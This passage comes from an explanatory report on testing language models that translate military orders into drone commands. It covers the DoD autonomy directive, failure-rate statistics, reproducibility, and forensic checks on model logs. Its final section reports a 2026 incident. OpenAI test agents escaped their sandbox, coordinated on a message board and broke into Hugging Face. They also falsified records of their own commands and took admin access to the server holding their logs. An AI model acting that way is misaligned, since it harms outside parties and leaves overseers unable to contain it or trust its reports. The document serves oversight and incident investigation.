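Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews but must still be tested. A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

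### Software that only translates

Whether this applies to software that only translates orders depends on the order and on the machine that receives it. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the surveillance drone at the bridge. The table applies the directive's definitions to that drone and to an armed version.

| Order and arrangement | Testing rules apply | Senior review |
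|---|---|---|
| "Watch the bridge until 0600", unarmed drone | No | No |
| The same order, armed drone that fires only at targets the officer picks | Yes | No |
| "Hit the lead truck", and the officer confirms the truck that the software has marked | Yes | No |
| "Hit the lead truck", with no confirmation | Yes | Open to argument |
| "Hit any truck that crosses the bridge" | Yes | Yes, apart from a few defensive exceptions |

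The last order needs a review because it names a class of targets, and under the directive, a class is not a group that an operator has selected.

The unconfirmed order to hit the lead truck is the hardest to classify. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A developer could argue that the officer selected the target by saying "the lead truck" and that the software merely recorded the choice. But if the camera shows two columns of trucks, the model decides which truck the phrase means, which looks very much like identifying the target. If the officer confirms the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, so a single click can determine whether three senior officials ever review it. But Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not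 demonstrate the control."

A developer could also sell the translator as a separate product and say it is not a weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies want to close that gap. In *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that officials still apply the directive's definition to the drone or missile, although the software that commands many drones may be what chooses the target. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They add that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That description is broader than their definition, because it would include nearly every order translator for an armed unit, not just those that pick targets.

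The department's plans may settle the matter in practice. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. As long as that remains true, order translators will probably count as semi-autonomous, and the services will approve them through ordinary purchasing rules.

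### Who writes the guidance and who applies it

The directive leaves the details of testing AI to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who must issue guidance on test practice and help develop common test tools. It also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan of 64 efforts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that 29 of the 64 were incomplete in April. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring.

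The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but a unit would depend on this monitoring to notice that its drones had begun to read an order differently.

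Meanwhile the department is trying to approve some weapons faster. On 28 September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that defend against drones. It covers only those weapons, but it shows what faster approval would mean for software whose behavior varies. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approval authorities must reuse another service's test results when they fit, and may grant interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk. The department's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds a rule against reviewing a weapon's safety twice when the "system, configuration and use case" are all the same, unless a material change brings new danger.

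For a language model, the word "configuration" would have to cover details such as the mathematical libraries and the chip. Verma changed about half of a model's texts by replacing one mathematical library, and the same model can behave differently on another chip. If the paperwork lists only the model's name, a second service could reuse the first service's safety review for a drone that reads some orders differently from the one tested.

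### Lawyers and diplomats

Most countries also have to review new weapons under international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own directive requires a legal review whenever a military service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

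A lawyer reviewing a weapon must check, among other things, whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that its users can't direct it at a specific military target or can't limit its effects. Loitering instead of patrolling is unlikely to matter here, but taking "the lead truck" to mean a bus would matter a great deal, so the lawyer needs to know how often the software does that. The law sets no failure rate above which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, and the limit can't be zero because no weapon hits its intended target every time. Under Hegseth's memorandum, lawyers should generally finish a counter-drone review within ten days of getting the necessary information. A lawyer on that schedule will mostly have to rely on trials that the developer has already run.

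The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as a guardian of the laws of war, warns that armies will struggle to comply with the law, particularly the rules protecting civilians, if they can't predict and limit what autonomous weapons do (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). It wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its 2021 position applied the ban on unpredictable weapons to those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

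It's hard to say whether that ban would cover a language model whose reading of an order varies, because the answer would depend on how a treaty defined "sufficiently". At temperature 1, a tester can estimate that the drone patrols on 27% of nights but can't tell which nights. At temperature zero with repeatable arithmetic, the tester knows exactly what the drone will do with an order already tested, but may know little about what it will do with the same order in other words. The Red Cross's proposal also concerns autonomous weapons, so it would probably not ban a translator whose operator confirms every target. Such a translator doesn't need senior review in Washington either.

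No such treaty is close. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The Red Cross said it regretted the result and noted that 163 states had backed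 a call for negotiations in a United Nations committee the month before.

Until at least 2028, then, national authorities will decide for themselves how much evidence of reliable order reading is enough.

### What ten clean runs show

Suppose a tester gives a drone the bridge order ten times and it loiters every time, as the officer wanted. If the drone's true rate of misreading is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual method looks for the rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

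$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten runs this gives 26%. A drone that misread the order in more than a quarter of runs could still pass ten out of ten about one time in twenty. Ten clean runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to 26%. (This doesn't mean that the rate is anywhere near 26%, only that the test can't rule it out.)

| Clean runs, no failures | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
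|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

After the first few rows, the limit is almost exactly three divided by the number of runs, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a temperature of 0.2, the bridge drone patrols in about seven of every thousand runs, so it would pass a ten-run test more than nine times in ten.

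Each misreading makes the test longer. To show a misreading rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 47,000 runs if the drone misreads one order and about 63,000 if it misreads two. The test also rejects many drones that meet the requirement. A drone that misreads one order in 30,000 is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs a system perhaps ten times better than required, which would pass about 74% of the time.

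Thirty thousand runs are practical in software, taking about three and a half days on one machine at ten seconds each. Flying a twenty-minute mission for each run would take 10,000 hours, so testers would have to simulate the position, battery level and camera image that the model receives with the order. Someone also has to know the right answer to each order, and checking the results by eye at ten seconds apiece would take another 83 hours.

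### More wordings instead of more runs

If a system is bitwise deterministic, a tester who runs one order 30,000 times has done one trial. The tester learns something new only by changing the input, and the failure rate becomes the share of inputs that the model misreads, weighted by how often each input occurs.

Even when a system samples, runs of one wording are not as good as separate trials, because a wording that confuses the model confuses it in many runs. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with a number ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same wording are no more alike than runs of different wordings, and 1 if all runs of a wording end alike. With m runs of each wording, a total of n runs is worth roughly

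$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Suppose a tester runs 100 wordings 300 times each, for a total of 30,000, and sees no failure:

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent trials | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.1 | about 970 | 1 in 325 |
| 1 (bitwise deterministic) | 100 | 1 in 34 |

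The formula comes from the study of averages and is only a rough guide to rare failures. The tester also can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so they have to assume a value or take one from another experiment. Running 30,000 different wordings once each removes the need for ρ. It is also the better design when the system samples its outputs, unless the tester wants to know the odds of failure for one particular order.

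The arithmetic assumes that the tester draws the wordings at random from the orders officers will really give. Paraphrases written by an engineer or generated by a language model are not a random sample of those orders. The robot models that Wang and colleagues tested did much better on one set of altered instructions than on another, so the result can depend heavily on who writes the wordings. Recordings of orders from exercises would be a better source. Watts and Cui collected 392 phrases from 37 submissions, so a few hundred officers could plausibly supply several thousand, though orders from the same officer would resemble one another.

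An average over wordings can hide a phrase that the drone always misreads. If officers use the phrase once in 20,000 orders, the drone can misread it every time and still meet a limit of 1 misreading in 10,000 orders. If the phrase is "mind the bridge" and only one captain uses it, in every night's orders, that captain's unit will face the error every night.

Accuracy scores can miss changes in an agent's behaviour when a prompt is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy on reworded prompts by its accuracy on the original ones, and cap the result at 1. An agent that gets 90% right with the original wording and 81% with the new wording scores 0.9. But if the new wording makes the agent fail some tasks it had passed and pass an equal number it had failed, it scores 1, even if its behaviour has changed on many tasks. Someone testing a weapon that reads orders should count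 the pairs of equivalent orders that led to different actions, and then check which action was right.

### The test range and the field

Repeated runs also resemble one another because they share a machine, and a lightly loaded server makes the same rounding errors each time. The server at a test range is likely to be lightly loaded, with one operator, one or two vehicles and little other work. In the field, the same server might process a brigade's orders and draft its reports, with a different mix of requests every second.

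A drone could pass 30,000 runs on the test range and still interpret the order differently on its first busy night. The risk is greatest at temperature zero, where testers are most likely to feel safe. At temperature 1, random sampling has a much larger influence than this effect, which changed the bridge drone's share of patrols by only about one percentage point.

A tester can reduce this gap by recording the traffic on a real headquarters server and replaying it during the trials. Testing a few fixed batch sizes would be less reliable, since Verma found that a flip can appear at one size and not at others. Batch-invariant software removes the problem. A drone that carries its own model mostly avoids it, provided the tests use the same chip and software as the aircraft.

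Test runs can also depend on each other for simpler reasons. If the testing software uses the same random seed for every run, all runs of a given input will be identical, whatever the temperature. If the agent remembers the conversation, it sees how it handled the first order when it receives the second, so ten runs without an error may show only that the model is copying its earlier responses.

### When the model changes during or after the tests

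These results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose a supplier replaces the model after 20,000 clean runs without telling anyone, and the tester completes another 10,000 clean runs. The total is 30,000, but only 10,000 of those runs tested the version that will go into service, so a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300 is still possible.

It is tempting to carry over the earlier evidence with a short check of the new version. Suppose the old version misread at most 1 in 10,000 orders, the system is deterministic, and the tester runs 3,000 of the old orders, drawn at random, through the new version. If every reading is unchanged, the new version has changed at most 1 reading in 1,000, by the rule of three. Any order that the new version misreads is either one that the old version also misread or one whose reading has changed, so the two limits add up:

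$$0.01\% + 0.10\% = 0.11\%$$

That is eleven times the original limit, and almost all of it comes from the short check. Each limit holds at 95% confidence, so the sum holds only at about 90%. The tester has to run another 30,000 orders to support the original claim, and then no longer needs the old results.

According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the June memorandum requires contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A supplier who releases a better model would not consider that degrading the system, but a newer model can be less consistent than the one it replaces, as GPT-6 Astra was on the auditing tasks. A contract for order-reading software should therefore require approval for any change to the weights or the serving software.

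The directive's duty to test changes helps only if the service knows that something has changed. A service that runs an open model on its own hardware controls when the model changes. A service that rents a model can check for changes by sending the same few hundred orders every day and comparing the results. If the system is bitwise deterministic and the supplier provides logits, a difference in a single digit proves that something has changed. If the system samples, the service has to detect a shift in how often the model chooses each action. Distinguishing a model that chooses to patrol 27% of the time from one that does so 40% of the time takes a couple of hundred runs of the order for reasonable reliability, and smaller shifts take far more.

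### One in a billion flight hours

Rabanser and colleagues cite the American civil aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If a drone receives one order per flight hour and misreads 1 in 10,000, it makes mistakes at 100,000 times that rate. Most misreadings would not be catastrophic, but if one in a thousand were, the drone would cause a catastrophe about every 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the target rate.

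Engineers don't use test flights to demonstrate a rate of one catastrophe per billion flight hours, because the rule of three would call for 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. They instead measure how often individual parts fail and then add backups. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. For software, engineers rely on the development process. Developers trace each requirement to the code and to the tests that check it, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically.

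Neither method transfers easily to a language model. Engineers can't identify the weights that make it interpret "watch" as "loiter". A second copy of the model is a poor backup because it will tend to misread the same orders. A different model would help more, but how much depends on whether the two misread the same orders, which testers would have to measure.

The calculation does work for ordinary software around the model. Suppose the model sends the drone towards a forbidden area in 1 order out of 10,000, and a geofence fails to stop it once in 100,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the drone enters the area once in a billion orders. But a geofence can't stop the drone from acting on a misread order inside the permitted area, so this protection covers only some of the harm.

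Failure rates per use suit orders better than rates per hour. Rabanser and colleagues put the strictest level in an international standard for safety equipment, SIL 4, at a dangerous-failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure to show. For equipment that acts only when called on, the standard sets that level at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so 30,000 such runs would just reach the looser end. A military authority could require that level of reliability in reading lethal commands and accept a much lower one for surveillance.

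### People misread orders too

Defenders of these systems can object that this holds software to a standard that no soldier meets. "Watch the bridge until 0600" is also ambiguous to a lieutenant. One platoon leader would put two people in a house with a view of the span, and another would send a patrol along the bank. Armies don't put lieutenants through 30,000 trials before letting them take orders. They accept such differences and often encourage them, because a subordinate on the spot may know better than the commander how to achieve the aim.

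Twenty lieutenants may read the order in several ways, but each will probably read it the same way tomorrow, and a commander soon learns what to expect from each. A model at temperature 1, however, can read the same order differently from one night to the next. The fair comparison is between a model's repeated runs and one soldier's repeated readings of the same order, or between several models and several soldiers.

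People can also answer questions. Before starting, a subordinate can explain the plan to the commander, who corrects it. Afterwards an investigator can ask what the subordinate understood. Part of this is available to machines. Showing the officer a plan to confirm does much the same work as that explanation, and the directive's provision that a weapon must break off or seek more input when it can't act as intended is a kind of questioning. But a person usually asks because something seems odd. A model that assigns 99% to the wrong reading gives no sign that there is anything to ask about. Its account of its own reasons is also just more generated text, and may not describe what produced the command. (People's accounts of their own reasons aren't wholly reliable either.)

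A lieutenant can learn that this captain's "watch" means a fixed post without forgetting what "hold" means, but retraining a model to correct its reading of "watch" may disturb its reading of other orders. Even adding a line about "watch" to the standing instructions changes the input for every order. Each correction therefore calls for new tests. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional hearing that AI systems based on statistics can also fail in different ways from traditional software, with relatively small changes in input leading to large changes in output. Their failures can differ from people's as well. An officer expects a tired soldier to mishear a grid reference, but would not expect a soldier who understands "stove" to misunderstand "hot plate".

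The model's one advantage over a soldier is that a tester can examine it far more thoroughly. No soldier would sit through thousands of versions of an order, and one who did would change during the testing.

There is little evidence to settle this dispute. The robot and drone tests with reworded instructions measured only machines. The wargame by Lamparth and colleagues put a similar crisis to 21 teams of experts and to language models, but the task was to decide what a country should do, not to interpret an order. Shrivastava and colleagues did not measure how much human advisers would vary.

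An army could collect the missing data in an ordinary exercise. Officers would write down what they meant by each of 200 orders, and 20 soldiers would mark on a map what they would do. The model would get the same orders and map. Some of the soldiers would see a selection of the orders again a month later, to measure how often one person's reading changes. With 4,000 readings, the study could estimate an error rate of about 1% to within roughly a third of a percentage point, or somewhat less precisely after allowing for similarities among each soldier's readings. It could show whether a model misreads orders noticeably more often than a soldier does, but not that either of them gets 9,999 of every 10,000 orders right.

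## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

A drone that has passed 30,000 trials can still misread an order in service. Suppose an officer types "Watch the bridge until 0600", the drone flies back and forth across the river instead of circling, and it hits a helicopter. Investigators will have to find out what the system did, how likely it was to do that, and why. They have several methods, but each answers only part of this.

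| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored output | Which command the model issued that night | How close the model came to issuing another |
| Exact replay, with the same input, seed and arithmetic | That this system turns this input into this command | How often other seeds would give the same command |
| Recomputing the probabilities of the logged tokens | How likely each token was, given the text before it | How often the model would reach the same command by another route |
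| Many fresh runs | How often the model gives each command | Which command it gave that night |

None of these methods directly shows why the model chose its action. Investigators can find part of the cause by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. If the drone loiters once they delete the previous night's conversation, in which the officer had asked for a patrol, then that conversation helped cause the error. At temperature zero with repeatable arithmetic, one run per change is enough. If the system samples, changing the input also changes which random draw falls on which token, even with the same seed. A different command may then result only from a different draw, so investigators must run each version many times.

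If the model reasons before it acts, the probability of "patrol" in the final command can make the choice look more certain than it was, because an earlier phrase may already have determined it. The log may show that the model had only a 3% chance of writing that phrase. Investigators can search the log for such unlikely phrases and rerun the model a few hundred times from just before each one to see how often it chooses a different action.

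### Why a failed rerun clears nobody

The obvious first step is to give the drone the same order again. In the Feynman test, 8 of 1,000 runs gave the physicist's birthplace as "New York City", a rate of 0.8%. If the drone reads the bridge order as a patrol equally rarely, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one patrol in 20 reruns is

$$1 - 0.992^{20} \approx 0.15$$

| Reruns | Chance of at least one patrol |
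|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 373 | 95% |
| 574 | 99% |

Twenty reruns without a patrol are therefore very weak evidence that the model was not at fault. Suppose the investigators initially think it equally likely that the model issued the patrol because of a rare reading of the order, or that the model never patrols on this order and the flight software was at fault. Twenty reruns would produce no patrol 85% of the time in the first case and always in the second, so the probability that the model was at fault falls only from 50% to 46%. After 373 reruns without a patrol, it is about 5%.

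A reading can be rare and still be what happened. If a model reads an order as calling for a patrol 0.8% of the time, a brigade that gives thirty such orders a day would see a patrol about every four days. Investigations start because something unusual has happened, so investigators will encounter rare readings far more often than testers do.

Even if a rerun produces a patrol, it shows only that the model can issue this command. The officer might have pressed the wrong button on the night of the incident, so only a record from that night can show whether the model or the officer caused the patrol.

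Reruns also need the original input, not just the typed order. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a tool for testing software agents, notes that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces its path, partly because the tools it calls read information that has since changed. The testing tool avoids this by recording each model answer and tool result and feeding them back during replay. Its full replays of six recorded failures were identical in 20 repetitions and did not call the model.

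Twenty identical replays of this kind could easily mislead a court, because replaying one recording twenty times does not show how often the model would give that command. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on another recording tool, distinguishes forensic replay, which reconstructs a run from stored evidence, from test replay, which sends the recorded inputs to a live model. Investigators need forensic replay to show what the drone did and test replay to estimate how likely the command was, and they should state which one they used.

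### Checking a log against the model

Investigators can rely on the stored output only if the record is accurate. Someone could have changed "patrol" to "loiter" in the log, or the drone could have been running a different version of the model from the one in the paperwork. Investigators can check the record by running the model again with the same seed and comparing the texts, but on an ordinary server the rerun can produce a different token, so even an accurate record can fail this check.

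Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a check that tolerates rounding. It works for models that sample with a recorded seed:

1. The investigator takes the logged input and the logged output and feeds both through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This gives the logits at every position, and is often three to five times faster than writing the text again. A flip at one position can't derail the rest, because the model reads the logged tokens instead of its own.
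2. At each position, the investigator regenerates the random noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logits.
3. The token with the highest total is the one that the trusted copy would have chosen. If the log has the same token, the position scores zero. Otherwise, it scores the difference between the two totals, up to a fixed maximum.
4. The investigator averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from runs known to be honest, which show how much difference rounding normally makes.

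In the earlier example of seeded sampling, "loiter" had a total of 1.37 and "patrol" 2.25, so the model chose "patrol". If someone later edits the log to read "loiter", that position scores 0.88, the difference between the two totals. Rounding is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, because one rounding step in bfloat16 is less than 0.02 for numbers of this size. The investigator has good reason to suspect that someone changed the log, or that the record has the wrong seed, input or model. If the totals had been within a few hundredths of each other, the investigator couldn't use this check to tell an edit from a change caused by rounding.

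Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with eight to thirty billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98% of tokens matched between the original run and the check. With 300 tokens, the method detected almost perfectly when a provider had secretly stored the model's weights in a much coarser four-bit format.

Drone commands are short. If each token has a 98% chance of matching, an untampered record of a 30-token command will contain at least one mismatch about 45% of the time, so a single small mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. A perfect match doesn't prove that the right model was running either, since slightly misconfigured models often produce the same token more than 95% of the time. To find out which version a drone carried, investigators should pool the tokens from every order it handled that week.

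The check also works best on the hardware that produced the log. For a thirty-billion-parameter Qwen model, differences between two NVIDIA chips hid a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the chips matched, the researchers could detect the change from a few thousand tokens. An army that wants to check its logs later should keep some of the same computers the drone uses.

Without the seed, an investigator can still compute how probable the logged tokens were. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, and that a dishonest provider can evade this check by adjusting the temperature. The method is also nearly useless for spotting a single edited word. If "loiter" had a probability of 73% and "patrol" 27%, either would look normal in the log.

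While the model writes, the system can also store fingerprints, which are compressed copies of the model's internal values. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a scheme designed to tolerate rounding differences, and Karvonen and colleagues describe another that detects the four-bit format from only two tokens, so fingerprints suit short commands. But they prove only that a text and a set of internal values match. Someone could write a false command, run it through the genuine model and store the matching fingerprints. A careful operator would record both the seed and the fingerprints.

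### What the system has to store

The methods above need a fuller record than Hydari and Iqbal's list of inputs, outputs and tool responses.

| What to store | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Every input token in order, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages | The typed order is a tiny part of what the model read |
| The audio of a spoken order and its transcript | The error may lie in the transcription |
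| Camera images and sensor readings that the model received | A replay with new ones is a different test |
| The model's weights, identified by a code computed from the file itself | One name can cover several versions |
| Chip, libraries, settings and batch | They affect the rounding |
| The temperature, other sampling settings and seed that the server applied | They decide which token the model drew |
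| Every tool result | Each becomes input for the next step |
| All output tokens, including reasoning, with the probabilities of the leading alternatives | They show where the choice was close |
| The command that the flight software received and the aircraft's track | They provide a check on the model's own log |
| The plan on the officer's screen, what the officer pressed and when | They show what a person approved |

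*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in groups of agents, adds that a run can be restarted from stored exchanges only if the log also records how the exchanges depend on one another. In a drone swarm, investigators would need to know whether drone 7 changed course before or after drone 3 reported a threat.

Storage space is a minor obstacle. At four bytes each, 22,000 tokens of tool descriptions take up 88 kilobytes. If the model writes 500 tokens and the log keeps 20 alternatives for each, at eight bytes per alternative, that adds 80 kilobytes. Ten thousand orders would fit in two gigabytes, not counting images and sound. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 take up 16 gigabytes, but one copy serves all the orders. Keeping the old chips and libraries working will be harder than storing the data.

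The log also has to be hard to alter. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends chaining the records with hashes, which are short codes that change if the data they are computed from change. Each record includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who edits an old record has to recompute every later one. If the drone regularly sends its latest hash to a separate computer, investigators can detect the edit by comparing hashes. *NovaFabric* surveyed the documentation of eleven tools for tracing agents in June 2026 and found none that protected its stored records in this way.

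Hashing can't reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it, which is a reason to retrieve the command from the flight software as well as from the model's log.

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show which step caused a failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark of logs from failed groups of agents, in which the best of three automatic methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. A person could probably do better in the bridge example, because it involves only one order and one command.

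### What a customer of a hosted model can keep

A customer who rents a model from a company cannot get much of this record. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). To use it with tools, a developer must use OpenAI's Responses interface. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a seed setting in the company's other main interface, but the setting does not guarantee identical output. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reports finding no seed setting in Responses. If that is still true, a customer who uses GPT-6 Astra to turn orders into tool calls can record neither a seed nor the token probabilities.

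| Item | GPT-6 Astra with tools | Open model on the operator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Input that the operator sent, and the command | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | No | Yes |
| Seed | Apparently not | Yes |
| Weights, chip and libraries | No | Yes |
| Repeating a run exactly | No | Yes, with repeatable arithmetic |
| Fresh runs years later | Only while OpenAI still offers the model | As long as the operator keeps everything working |

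Older OpenAI models can return the probabilities of up to 20 alternative tokens at each position, along with a code called the system fingerprint. In an older guide, OpenAI said this code might change a few times a year as it updated its servers. Microsoft, which offers its own version of the service, warns that even with a seed, answers generally become less repeatable when the developer allows longer ones.

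A customer may log a setting that had no effect. OpenRouter says Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature a developer requests. If the developer requested a temperature of zero, a log copied from the request would show zero even though the model had sampled. The log therefore has to record the temperature the server applied, which customers often can't see.

A model's name also doesn't reliably identify the version that ran. OpenAI's changelog shows that the company replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault that had made them worse at interpreting images and advised customers to repeat their tests. If a drone using either model had misinterpreted an image on 24 September, a rerun on 26 September would have tested the repaired version under the same name.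 OpenAI plans to shut down whisper-1, a model that transcribes speech, on 26 February 2027, so an investigator who wants to check how it transcribed an order would have to test it before then.

A provider could in principle prove what it ran without revealing its model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that methods like the one Karvonen and colleagues use need the weights, the full context and the seed, which customers of closed models never have. Song proposes that the provider publish a commitment (a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them) and attach a mathematical proof to each response. Such a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song designed the check to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, so at the default settings it accepts a response in which the provider has replaced just under half of the tokens.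 It therefore could not rule out a change to the one word "patrol".

### The Hugging Face investigation

The fullest public investigation of what language-model agents did, and why, concerns a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated, and METR, which evaluates AI models, independently reviewed the agents' behavior. Both published reports on 26 August.

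OpenAI connected its agents to the attack by matching its records with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to look at its test agents. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys on 20 July among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found that account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Neither company could have settled the matter so quickly from its own logs alone. Similarly, if a drone hits a helicopter, investigators may find the helicopter's records just as useful as the drone's.

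METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

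The choice of records affected what METR could conclude. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for use of the board. METR says it substantially expanded and revised its report as a result. To test how complete the new set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

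The reasoning logs changed the account of the agents' motive. In late July Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. After reading the transcripts, METR judged that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many had impossible tasks and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although, as METR understands it, OpenAI used no such check. Network records could have shown what the agents took, but not this belief. OpenAI's report emphasizes the agents' inference that Hugging Face might host solutions more than METR does.

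Some of the records were also false. The agents wanted to hide evidence from the scorer they imagined. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found tool calls that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot. But its automatic search missed some known examples, and METR couldn't rule out that agents had deleted or edited other records. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. A military log should be stored on a computer that the model cannot write to.

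METR could not read a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days on site. It gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR says it can't rule out that they lied. An army investigating an incident with hundreds of drones would have the same difficulty, and could reduce it by having a model other than the one under investigation do the reading.

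METR worked from the records instead of rerunning the attack. It had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident and which even OpenAI's own researchers could not use. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so someone could run the model again, though a faithful rerun would also need tens of thousands of agents, the same shared server, and Hugging Face's systems as they were in July. But the security faults that the agents had exploited were in ordinary code, and OpenAI worked with JFrog, which makes the server software, to reproduce them.

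It is still unclear how likely the attack was. Dividing 700 attackers by the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched would not give a useful probability, because the agents persuaded and instructed one another, which makes the test closer to one trial than to tens of thousands. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. This suggests that the cooperation was not a fluke, but METR did not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR's remit also excluded how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

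### Traceability and the commander

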